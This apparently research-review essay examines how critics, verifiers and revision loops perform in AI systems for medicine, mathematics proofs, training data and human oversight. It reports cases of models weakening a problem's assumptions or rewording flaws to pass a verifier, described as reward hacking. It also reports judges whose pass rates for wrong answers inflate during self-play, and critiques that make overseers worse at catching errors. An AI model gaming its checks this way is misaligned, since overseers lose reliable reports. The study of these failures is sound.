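The multi-agent answers' gains came mainly from usefulness, consistency and covering every part of the question. They were not clearly safer or more accurate than the single-agent answers. In the main model judge's ratings, 13.3% of multi-agent answers and 15.0% of single-agent ones had at least one critical failure, such as an invented number. The multi-agent answers contained fewer invented numbers but more often misstated whether a result was normal or which way a trend was going. Three of the four judges' ratings showed no significant improvement in numerical accuracy, and none showed one in medical safety.

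The baseline was also unlikely to cover everything, because it could call only one specialised agent per question and most questions needed two or more. The final editing step could not fill in the missing parts. A capable model answering normally in a single pass would at least have attempted the whole question.

Length may also explain some of the preference, since the multi-agent answers were about a third longer on average. Among the 22 pairs of similar length, one evaluator preferred the multi-agent answer in 13 and the other in 11, neither of which differs significantly from an even split. A sample this small could easily miss a moderate preference, but studies of revision still need to compare answers of similar length.

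Guan and colleagues' system, Healink, answers patients' questions after a consultation or hospital stay. It looks up the patient's records and prescriptions, searches for medical evidence, and blocks advice about drugs the patient has not been prescribed. Sixteen physicians rated replies in 85 real cases for accuracy and completeness, from 0 to 3 on each, without knowing who or what had written them. Healink running on GPT-5 scored 4.93 out of 6, and its three other versions scored between 4.62 and 4.78. The replies physicians had originally sent to the patients scored 4.33.

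The physicians who wrote those replies were handling 40 to 60 questions per shift, and most of Healink's advantage was in completeness. The result shows that the system can write a fuller reply than a busy doctor, but not that it improves on what the underlying models would have written alone.

Only a model judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compared DeepSeek's replies with and without Healink. It scored replies in 400 cases, partly on how many of the points in the physician's reply they covered. On this coverage measure, DeepSeek scored 5.87 out of 10 alone and 7.33 inside Healink. Its score for medical authority hardly changed, from 8.30 to 8.41. Coverage is a questionable measure of quality here because it favours replies similar to the physicians' own, which the blinded physicians rated lowest. The gain could also come from Healink's access to records and evidence that DeepSeek did not have on its own,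 rather than from dividing the work among agents.

The researchers emphasise that GPT-4 Turbo and the physicians ranked the versions of Healink differently, but their figures are inconsistent. In one part of the paper, the DeepSeek version has GPT-4 Turbo's highest coverage score, 7.33, although the physicians preferred the GPT-5 version. Elsewhere, the GPT-5 version's coverage score is 8.02, which would put it first with both GPT-4 Turbo and the physicians, and they would then disagree about the size of its lead. On completeness, the physicians put the GPT-5 version only 0.08 points ahead of the next version on their three-point scale, a much smaller lead than GPT-4 Turbo gave it.

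If the judge did exaggerate GPT-5's lead, self-preference is one possible reason. Guan and colleagues chose GPT-4 Turbo because they wanted a judge independent of the models they were testing, but OpenAI made both GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5. The physicians' ratings were also noisy, with scores more than one point away from the reference scores in about a quarter of cases, so small differences between versions of Healink may mean little. Physicians did not rate the comparison most relevant to a developer, between Healink and the same models working alone.

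## What specialists found in proofs that had passed a model verifier

Mathematics offers a clearer test of whether a critic's approval is reliable than finance does, because specialists can often say whether a proof is right, while two finance professionals can reasonably disagree about which brief is more useful. Several mathematical systems use a critic, which their developers call a verifier, to determine when a proof is finished, and specialists have checked many of the proofs that passed.

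### How Aletheia decides that a proof is finished

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's Aletheia, in which a Generator, a Verifier and a Reviser work in a loop, using ordinary mathematical language, until the Verifier approves the proof or the attempts run out. The researchers made verification a separate step because they had noticed that a model could find flaws in a finished answer that it had missed while writing it. They suggest this may happen because training rewards guessing or because a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong answer look well supported.

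The Verifier's objections guide the revision, and if it never approves a proof, Aletheia can report that it has no solution instead of returning its best wrong attempt. On an internal set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of the problems, and human experts marked more than 82% of those answers correct. It also beat Gemini Deep Think running on the same base model, even when Deep Think used more computation. This is some evidence that the loop's gains don't come only from extra computation, although the researchers could not control Aletheia's computation precisely.

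Using the same verifier to guide revision and to approve the result has a cost. Suppose that the generator cannot solve a problem, and that the verifier wrongly approves any one flawed draft with probability $g$. If its verdicts are independent, the chance that it approves at least one of $k$ flawed drafts is

$$1 - (1-g)^k.$$

With $g = 0.05$ and ten drafts, this probability is 40%, so a verifier that rarely passes a flawed proof can still be fairly likely to pass one over a whole run. Real verdicts are not independent, however. A verifier that has found a flaw once may keep finding it, but a reviser that cannot fix the flaw may reword it until the verifier no longer flags it.

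### 700 Erdős problems

A website run by Thomas Bloom lists more than 1,100 questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia on the 700 that the site then marked as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Human mathematicians could grade 200 of these as right or wrong and found the other 12 ambiguous.

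| What the graders found | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| The argument was fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| The argument was correct, but did not address the intended question | 50 | 25.0% |
| The argument was correct and addressed the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two-thirds of the graded answers were wrong, although all of them had passed the Verifier. The filter was still useful because it reduced the number of answers people had to read from 700 to 212. If every answer that Aletheia withheld was wrong, it stopped 488 of 625 wrong answers, or 78%. Nobody graded the withheld answers, and the true figure is lower if some of them were correct. Most of the problems were too hard for the system, so it produced far more wrong proofs than correct ones, and wrong proofs were still the majority among the answers that passed.

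The 68.5% figure is uncertain. Most of the first graders were not specialists in the relevant field, and they worked quickly to produce a list of 27 candidates for the specialists, so they may have rejected some correct proofs. Careful graders could also disagree. Five mathematicians assessed Aletheia's original proof of problem 1051, which justified an important step by appeal to "standard comparison theorems". Four accepted the step as standard and one rejected it as too loose, and they still disagreed after discussing it.

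The 50 answers in the middle row of the table were logically sound, but they interpreted the question in a way Erdős did not intend, often one that made it trivial. Many of his terms have more than one accepted meaning, and Aletheia was not given the website's conventions. In other cases the website's version of the problem contained a copying error, or Erdős himself had stated it badly. A verifier that checks each deduction would pass all of these answers, and one given the same incomplete question as the generator is unlikely to detect the misinterpretation.

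Judged on logic alone, 31.5% of the answers were correct, but only 6.5% (13 answers) were useful to someone who wanted the original question answered. For five of those 13 problems, Aletheia had found published solutions, and for four more it had independently rediscovered existing ones. The other four results were apparently new, though two solved only part of the problem. The researchers had at one stage counted nine new results, but the number fell as they and outside experts found earlier solutions.

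### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research to test whether AI systems could answer questions whose solutions had never been public (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). They kept the answers encrypted for about a week.

In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Aletheia on newer Gemini models. Neither version produced a solution to four of the problems. At least two academic mathematicians, some with ties to Google, assessed the answers to the other six.

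| Problem | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to five of seven assessors |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |

The headline result of six problems solved out of ten counts the better answer to each problem. The team chose its preferred answers partly by using its own mathematical expertise, which an ordinary user might not have. Version A alone produced six proofs, four of them correct. Version B alone produced five correct proofs, counting the disputed one.

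The assessors of problem 8 agreed about the mathematics in version B's proof but disagreed about whether the proof was correct. None found an error, though most thought parts of two steps were vague. The team had defined "correct" as publishable after minor revisions, and the assessors differed over whether a proof with those gaps met that standard.

The failures also suggest that a further model check may add little. After the loop finished, Gemini Deep Think reviewed every proof again, instructed to act as a strict journal referee. It caught a wrong answer to problem 3, which the team then left out. But it marked version A's inadequate proof of problem 8 and version B's misreading of problem 5 as correct. It judged version A's proof of problem 7 fixable and revised it, but the revision was still critically flawed.

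That proof assumed that a rule about the Euler characteristic, a topological quantity, holds without a condition it needs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) explains why a later verifier based on GPT-5.4 had trouble with the same mistake. To show that the step fails, a model needs a counterexample, but suitable ones are scarce online and the model doesn't already know them. A specialist may recognise the missing condition immediately.

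### QED and its 17 accepted proofs

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system designed around failures like these. Its prover and verifier run in separate contexts, so the verifier sees the problem and the finished proof but not the reasoning that produced it. The verifier first compares the statement in the proof with the original problem word by word, and fails the proof if anything has changed. The researchers added this check because models sometimes made a problem easier by changing an assumption, which the researchers regard as a form of reward hacking.

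Next, the verifier opens every cited source and checks that it contains the exact result the proof relies on, and that the result applies. The verifier reviews the proof's logic line by line only if the proof passes these checks. The prover also has to label the hardest original steps and explain them in full, because models tended to explain the easy parts at length and call the difficult ones "straightforward".

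Specialists contributed 18 research projects, and QED solved five. With GPT-5.5 as both prover and verifier, QED produced 214 candidate proofs and the verifier accepted 17. The specialists then accepted all 17.

This is an impressive result, but 17 is a small number. If a share $p$ of all the proofs that this verifier accepts were wrong, the chance of seeing 17 correct ones in a row would be $(1-p)^{17}$, assuming that the cases are independent. Setting this equal to 5% gives

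$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/17} \approx 0.16.$$

At 95% confidence, the data are therefore compatible with up to about 16% of accepted proofs being wrong.

The 17 proofs were probably not independent cases, because QED solved only five projects and several proofs must have come from the same one. An and colleagues also asked specialists outside probability to assess no more than one proof per problem, so many of the 17 probably came from the two probability projects that QED solved, both contributed by the same specialist. If the 17 proofs counted as only five independent cases, the upper limit would be about 45%.

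The paper also doesn't report how many of the 197 proofs the verifier rejected were correct. A verifier can avoid accepting wrong proofs by rejecting nearly everything, and this one rejected 92% of candidates. Rejecting so many may be the right choice when a specialist's time is scarce.

QED produced no wrong proofs in 17 and Aletheia produced 137 in 200, but this does not show that QED has the better verifier, because the studies differed in other ways. QED used a later model from a different company. Its problems came directly from specialists who could explain what they meant, whereas Aletheia worked from a website with some faulty statements. Many of the Erdős graders were also screening quickly outside their own fields. In both studies, including Aletheia's First Proof run, the specialists knew that they were assessing proofs from a particular AI system. That knowledge does not change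 what counts as a clear error, but it could influence whether a specialist accepts a vague step.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of critique. An and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 Pro five single attempts at each of two probability problems that QED had solved, and none of the ten produced a complete proof. But QED's basic loop of proving and verifying also failed on both. QED solved them only in a mode that first divided the proof into a detailed plan, so planning seems to have mattered at least as much as the critic.

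### A blind comparison with a single pass

The second round of First Proof, in June 2026, comes closer to measuring a gain as judged by experts. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran four AI systems on ten new problems. About 30 specialists refereed the proofs, two or three per proof, without knowing which system had written each one. The editors counted a problem as solved if the proof was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

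One entry was GPT-5.5 Pro with a single prompt. Another was *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same model as both author and critic in a loop. The critic keeps the context from earlier rounds but is reset every third round, and a proof passes only if a fresh critic also approves it. The author can get help from a panel of other models or have an agent run calculations. A technical fault stopped ProofCouncil from answering problem 6, so the table omits it.

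| System | Main model | Solved (of 9) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | GPT-5.5 Pro | 4 | $106 |
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA's system | GPT-5.5 Pro | 4 | $4,581 |
| Princeton's system | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $942 |

ProofCouncil solved every problem that the single prompt did, plus problems 3 and 5. All three referees called its proof of problem 5 essentially flawless, and the proof included a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the human solution did. This is good evidence that a system with a critic can produce a proof that the same model misses in one attempt. But an advantage of two problems could easily be chance (p = 0.5), and ProofCouncil cost about 30 times as much. UCLA's system cost even more and solved the same four problems as the single prompt.

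ProofCouncil cost about as much per problem as 30 separate attempts. The organisers did not test that baseline, which would need some way to pick out the correct proof. ProofCouncil's helpers further complicate the comparison. On problem 3, Claude Opus suggested a correct direction, but the critic rejected every version of a solution that the referees later passed.

That false rejection is understandable. The problem asked which probabilities satisfy a certain inequality, and both ProofCouncil and the human solution answered this for only some probabilities. A critic that read the question literally could fairly have called the answer incomplete.

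The critic also made the opposite mistake on problem 8, where it accepted a proof whose central claim did not appear in the cited sources. The referees recommended either rejection or major revisions. On problem 10, the critic that had the history of earlier rounds accepted seven versions of an incomplete proof, while fresh critics rejected all seven. This is only one problem, but it is consistent with the essay experiment, in which a judge with the conversation history gave inflated scores and a fresh copy did not.

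A proof could receive a passing verdict without being ready to publish. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 2 followed a published paper so closely that it reused the argument's labels, but it never cited the paper. The referees noted that a journal would probably reject a human submission for this, but the rules put correctness first. Abouzaid and colleagues also report that the AI proofs often covered routine steps in great detail and the hardest ones only briefly.

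*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in the third round, in October 2026, ProofCouncil passed nine of ten problems and GPT-6 Astra passed seven. The problems and the scoring had changed, so results from the two rounds cannot be pooled. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that another system, Siege, declined to answer half of the problems and passed three of the other five, so the answers it did give were still not reliable.

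### Stricter verifiers and formal proofs

Verifiers that work in ordinary language have improved since the Erdős study. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes OSVerify, which Liu helped develop. One agent proposes possible errors in a proof, and another decides whether each is real. In a test on proofs from First Proof, with gpt-oss-120b as the model and a 5% limit on false rejections, OSVerify caught 58% of the invalid proofs, while a vote among 16 separate reviews caught 36%. OSVerify also beat voting at every token budget compared, so in this test dividing the critic's work between agents was more effective than repeating the whole review.

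With a stronger model, OSVerify found a mistake in each of eleven mathematics preprints from OpenAI. The company's internal review had missed these mistakes, but experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after correction, so a verifier can correctly report an error in a proof even when the theorem is true.

Formal proof checking gives a much firmer verdict. The statement and every step of a formal proof are written in a language that a program can check. Lean, the best-known system, uses a small core program to confirm that each step follows from the definitions and axioms. In August 2026, OpenAI released Lean-checked proofs for ten open problems. In November, L. Alpöge of Anthropic announced that, working with Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof in Lean, and Liu puts its reported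 length at about 17 million lines.

The error rates for Aletheia and QED therefore describe how well particular verifiers worked between December 2025 and mid-2026 on proofs in ordinary language, not the limits of what AI can prove today.

A formal checker also removes the danger of repeated attempts. Its chance of approving an invalid proof, $g$ in the earlier formula, is effectively zero, so a system can submit a million drafts without an invalid one being accepted by chance. But the checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. If the system also writes that statement, it can pass by proving something easier than the original problem.

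An expert still has to compare the formal statement with the original question. Liu reports that when OpenAI released a Lean-checked result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, researchers disputed whether the formal statement captured the informal one. SiliconANGLE (2026) makes the same point about the ten results from August, and adds that mathematicians also have to judge whether each result matters.

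In the Erdős study, Aletheia correctly solved problem 75 as stated on the website, which had copied it accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős's own wording was flawed and that he had meant something else. Lean could have certified Aletheia's answer to a faithful translation of the problem without revealing the mistake in the wording.

A formal check also doesn't establish that a result is new or that it credits earlier work, and it may not help people understand the argument. An AI system solved Erdős problem 728 with a proof in Lean, but the formal proof was hard to digest. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) therefore explains it in ordinary mathematical language, and was written with substantial help from ChatGPT.

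## Critique and revision as training data and as help for human overseers

A bad revision does limited harm if only one person reads it. The harm can be greater when developers train a model on revised answers or on a judge's verdicts, because a fault that the judge wrongly rewards can then appear in every answer the trained model gives. Developers also show critiques to the people who rate a model's answers. Those ratings become training data too, so a critique that misleads a rater can also affect the model.

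### Constitutional AI

In the best-known early example, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic researchers trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without human labels showing which answers were harmful. Human guidance on harm came only from 16 short written principles and a few worked examples. The process started with a model that had been trained to be helpful but not cautious.

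1. **Draft.** The model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. **Critique.** The researchers ask the model to identify what is harmful in its answer, using a principle drawn at random. The model replies that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. **Revision.** The model rewrites its answer and now advises against the idea. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are four revisions.
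4. **Training on the revisions.** A fresh model learns from the revised answers to about 183,000 such prompts, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. The critiques themselves are left out.
5. **Model judgments.** The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a judge model chooses between them according to a random principle.
6. **Preference training.** These verdicts, together with human verdicts on helpfulness, train a *preference model* that can score any answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant to earn higher scores.

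Critique and revision therefore supply only the starting point, and the judge's verdicts shape the final model's behaviour on harmful requests.

In about 18,000 comparisons between models, crowdworkers found the final assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than an older one trained on human labels of harm. But the researchers had told them to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an equally harmless evasive one. The older assistant was trained on labels from a period when workers rewarded evasive answers, so some of the advantage probably came from the change in instructions.

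For large models, a preference model trained on human labels scored direct revisions about as highly as revisions made after a critique. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were still generally less harmful than its drafts. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found a similarly limited benefit in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Critiques improved a model's summaries more than a plain request to revise did, but only if the system wrote several critiques and used the best. Picking the best of eight plain revisions looked like a stronger method for the same computation.

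Constitutional AI also shows how a judge's preferences can become a model's habits. When reinforcement learning went on too long, the assistant became too harsh or added stock reassurance to its replies. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one version rejected the idea and then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are," a fine sentiment that has little to do with the question. The researchers reduced the problem by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction and by using all 16 rather than one. When the judge reasoned before choosing, they also limited its stated confidence to between 40% and 60%, because near-certain verdicts made the assistant's replies more extreme.

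In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) briefly mention more recent practice at Google DeepMind. They write that even if AI raters took over the training of models entirely, human input might still be used to train those raters and human judgments to evaluate them, "as is the case today". The remark leaves open how much training relies on AI raters and whether it uses revised answers. But if human judgments are the standard for AI raters, errors in those judgments can spread to the raters and to the models they train.

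### What a trained critic is rewarded for

Most of the pipelines in earlier sections prompt an existing model to act as critic. Training a critic requires deciding what makes a critique good. In *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pool and filter critiques from several models, a method they call MultiCritique. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* trains a critic for writing and research tasks that have no checkable answer. *EnGRICH*, which draws on critiques written by people, trains a judge that writes a critique before choosing between two answers.

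| Source | What earns a reward | Where the reward comes from | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | Few flawed criticisms, and advice that leads to higher-scoring revisions | GPT-4 and a reward model | Two critique benchmarks |
| *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* | A real weakness that the reviser addresses and improves | gpt-oss-120b | Model judges, and a small blind comparison by students |
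| *EnGRICH* | The right choice between two answers, and coverage of key points | Preference labels, and models trained on human critiques | Preference benchmarks, and GPT-5.5 for critique quality |

In MultiCritique, GPT-4 and three other models independently list the faults in an answer. GPT-4 then sorts the criticisms into seven quality categories, discards or corrects the flawed ones and merges the rest into a single critique. The researchers did not let the models discuss the answer, because they had found that one model's critique easily influenced the others.

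A critic first learns to imitate the merged critiques. It then learns from pairs in which GPT-4 found one critique much less flawed than the other. To check GPT-4's choice, four small models each revise the answer eight times in response to each critique, and the pair is kept only if the preferred critique leads to higher average scores from a reward model. For mathematics problems, the revisions are checked against the correct answer instead. This is a sensible way to catch GPT-4's mistakes, but for open-ended questions it also teaches the critic to give advice that raises the reward model's score. Training on these pairs raised the critic's results by 6.3 points on one benchmark and 0.5 on the other.

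In this approach, a revision can improve for reasons unrelated to the critique. The co-evolving study addresses this weakness with a judge that is given the question, draft, critique and revision together, and scores whether the critique led to the improvement it described. The critic writes four critiques of the same draft, the same model revises the draft in response to each, and the critic learns from the differences in score.

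The researchers also ran a placebo test in which they gave a reviser, Qwen3-8B, different kinds of feedback on the same drafts. The drafts averaged 72.33 on WritingBench, a writing benchmark.

| Feedback given to the reviser | Change in score |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| Generic advice | +1.01 |
| The trained critic's comments on a different answer | +0.55 |
| Comments from gpt-oss-120b, without special training | +1.49 |
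| The trained critic's comments on this answer | +2.78 |

Just asking for a revision produced about a third of the trained critic's gain. The rest depended on receiving the right critique, which is some of the best-controlled evidence that a critique's content matters. However, the gain is in a judge's scores, and the untrained critic did only half a point better than no critique, even though it was a far larger model than the reviser.

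The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B to prefer its improved revisions to its first drafts. This raised the score of its single-pass answers to 75.96, or to 76.72 when the critic and writer took turns training over three rounds. Revisions guided by the untrained critic had brought the writer's score to 75.41, so by this measure training the critic added only about half a point.

The difference was clearer to human judges, three university students who compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them. By majority vote, they preferred the writer taught with the trained critic on 35 prompts and the writer taught with the untrained critic on 7. The other 8 were ties or had no majority. The students were not experts in the prompts' subjects, but their votes are good evidence that the gain was not just a quirk of the model judges.

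*EnGRICH* starts from a problem with training judges on their verdicts alone. A judge choosing between two answers is right half the time by guessing, so training can reward a poor critique that happened to precede the right choice. Its researchers used 60,000 pairs of answers, 12,000 of which came with human critiques. From those critiques, one model learned to list the key points that a good critique of each pair should cover, and another learned to check whether a critique covered them. If a critique gets $m$ points right, omits $u$ and misstates $e$, its score is

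$$\frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

A critique that gets three of five points right, omits one and misstates one scores $6/9$, or 0.67. Omitting both of the other points would raise this to 0.75, so a misstatement lowers the score more than an omission does. A complaint about something outside the list doesn't lower the score, so the formula does little to discourage invented faults unless they lead the judge to choose the wrong answer, in which case the judge receives no credit for its critique.

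With Gemma3-12B as the judge, average accuracy on seven preference benchmarks was 70.3%, compared with 67.4% when training rewarded only the right choice. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 found unreliable critiques behind 17% of the judge's correct verdicts, versus 26% without the key-point reward.

The researchers also used both judges to train a small Qwen model. With the judge rewarded only for its choices, the Qwen model's score on Arena-Hard, where another model grades open-ended answers, rose from 15.2 to 19.2, but its score on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow explicit instructions, fell from 84.8 to 83.7. With the *EnGRICH* judge, both scores rose, to 21.4 and 87.1. The IFEval drop is small enough to be noise, but the contrast is what one would expect if better critiques made the judge less likely to reward style alone.

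### The hidden-answer audit

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, directly measured how far a judge's verdicts can drift from the truth during training, which none of the earlier tests shows. Qwen3-4B wrote several answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judged them. Training then taught it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. Zhou hid the correct answers from the model during both writing and judging, and used them only to measure accuracy.

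After two rounds of this *self-play*, the judge's pass rate had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy had stayed at about 0.20. The judge was already passing far too many answers before training, and self-play widened the gap between its pass rate and accuracy from about 0.5 to 0.74. A control run that rewarded correct answers instead did not inflate the judge's pass rate.

The wrong answers also became more convincing to judges that had played no part in the training.

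| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the writer itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from one training run. The panel did worse on average over three runs, accepting 65% of the errors. Zhou emphasises that the judges share a blind spot, and their mistakes did overlap. But each judge alone was so lenient that the panel in this run would still have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers if their mistakes had been independent. When the panel's verdict was used as the training reward, the panel accepted more of the writer's errors, 73%, and a judge outside the reward also accepted errors more often.

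Zhou kept the writer's accuracy artificially low by switching off its reasoning mode. This matters because the gap between pass rate and accuracy cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so an accurate writer leaves less room for inflation. With reasoning on and a starting accuracy of 84%, the gap was only 0.09. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs. The results are most worrying for tasks that a model usually gets wrong, which are also the tasks where a developer most needs a reliable judge.

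Zhou found a remedy for these problems. The judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer, but only 1% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. Using a judge that solved each problem itself as the training reward stopped the inflation, although the writer became no more accurate. The remedy depends on a judge that can solve the problem, and Qwen3-4B could solve about 93% of these. On programming tasks, committing to a solution first made the smallest judge slightly worse. Essays and reports have no single answer to match, and Zhou leaves adapting the method to them for future work.

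The audit tests training on a judge's verdicts, as in the second half of Constitutional AI, and involves no written critiques. But a critic that approves wrong answers in the same way would also let them into the training data.

### Critiques shown to people

Researchers have also tried using critiques to help people judge answers. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, paid labellers looked for faults in summaries of stories and articles, and some of them could see up to eight critiques from a model. Those with critiques found about 50% more faults, in about the same time per fault, and gave the model's summaries an average of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 from those without.

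Finding more faults is useful only if the faults are real, so the researchers had some labellers write misleading summaries with a known flaw. Other labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers of these summaries judged about the same share of criticisms valid, 71% with help and 73% without. But labellers made more criticisms with help, so the number of valid ones per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 and the number of invalid ones from roughly 0.2 to 0.4. Most of the additional faults were minor.

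OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, reviewed code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then rate critiques of that code without knowing who or what had written them. The researchers trained CriticGPT on these ratings. Ratings were more consistent when the bugs were known, and critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse.

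CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On ChatGPT code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the model's critique to a human one in 63% of cases. But the model also reported more nonexistent bugs and raised more trivial complaints than the contractors did. Contractors who edited its critiques were about as thorough as the model and made fewer false complaints than it did, though more than contractors working alone.

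CriticGPT also reviewed training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, other contractors checked the answer with the help of its critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's quality. Without a critique, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the critique's benefit, because the 24% comes only from answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some contractors may also have accepted plausible but incorrect critiques.

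McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data and a better model, but did not test this. They acknowledged that a critic could introduce consistent errors of its own into people's ratings, and that they did not know what balance of missed and invented bugs would be best for training.

### More accurate, or only more confident?

An overseer has to accept good answers as well as find faults in bad ones. Suppose that an assistant's verdict is right in a share $a$ of cases. Seeing its advice raises the overseer's accuracy by $g$ in those cases and lowers it by $h$ in the rest. The overall change is

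$$a\,g - (1-a)\,h.$$

If the assistant is right 60% of the time, its advice helps on average as long as the harm $h$ is less than 1.5 times the benefit $g$. At 95%, the advice still helps on average when the harm is almost 19 times the benefit. A persuasive assistant can therefore raise average accuracy while making the overseer much worse at catching the assistant's mistakes, which is the main reason to have an overseer.

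In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could do better than trusting a model. They gave 192 people difficult questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, each with two possible answers. A GPT-3.5 model was right on three of each person's four questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71% after they questioned the model, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting its original answer.

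Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They were not significantly more accurate overall than the others, but they were more accurate when the model was wrong, which is useful if the aim is to catch errors. In a second experiment, people researched a model's answers online, some with the model's guidance on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

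Jain and colleagues studied which parts of an assistant's advice help and which mislead. Crowdworkers checked factual sentences written by Gemini, and an AI rater checked the same sentences with a search engine. The AI was more accurate overall, at 87.7% against 80.6% for a majority vote of people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were more accurate, at 71.3% against 60.5%. The researchers therefore left those sentences to people and tested nine kinds of AI assistance.

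When the AI's verdict was right, showing individual raters only the search results and quotations from sources raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with this help and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong, so there was no clear benefit overall. A critique that states a fault resembles this fuller advice, but if it quotes the relevant passage, the reader at least has something to check.

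When people with this evidence rated the uncertain sentences and the AI rated the rest, accuracy on the full set was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help. However, the ratings without help came from an earlier round, and some of the later raters had more practice. With practice, individuals without help improved from an average of 75.1% on the full set at the start to 82.7% in a still later round. By then, showing evidence no longer improved raters' accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than raters who had no help.

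## How to design a blind expert comparison that could settle the dispute

No study so far has all the controls needed to separate the three views. Yao and colleagues used blinded experts but had no equal-compute baseline. Mirzaei matched compute, but only on mathematics questions with exact answers. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* tested whether the content of a critique mattered, but with a model judge. One study could combine these controls by asking experts to compare several versions of the same answer.

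### Four versions of each answer

Suppose that researchers collect real questions from one field, such as tax law or cardiology, and produce four answers to each.

| Version | How the models produce it | What a comparison with the full pipeline tests |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | One draft | Whether the whole process helps |
| Equal-compute baseline | Several drafts, merged by one more call | Whether the loop is a good use of computation |
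| Revision without a critique | The same single-pass draft, rewritten after a plain request to improve it | Whether the critique matters |
| Full pipeline | The same single-pass draft, critiqued and then revised | – |

Both kinds of revision start from the single-pass answer, so that a lucky draft cannot favour one of them.

The equal-compute baseline needs the most care. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources that a study should record: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, running time, independent attempts, and tool calls. No baseline can match all six, so before seeing any results, the researchers should announce which ones they will match.

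Suppose the question is 500 tokens long, each answer 1,500 and the critique 500. Counting everything the models read and write, the draft uses 2,000 tokens, the critique 2,500 and the revision 4,000, for a total of 8,500. A baseline that writes two separate drafts and then merges them uses 9,000. The baseline uses slightly more tokens, so if the pipeline still wins, its token use can't be the reason.

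The count should cover the tokens a model uses, not the number it is allowed. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) gave single agents ten times the usual output limit, and every model stopped before reaching it. One Qwen model still beat debate on a set of hard questions, scoring 66.7% against 60.7% and using 619 tokens against 17,401. If a single agent stops this early and loses, the comparison is unfair because debate used far more tokens.

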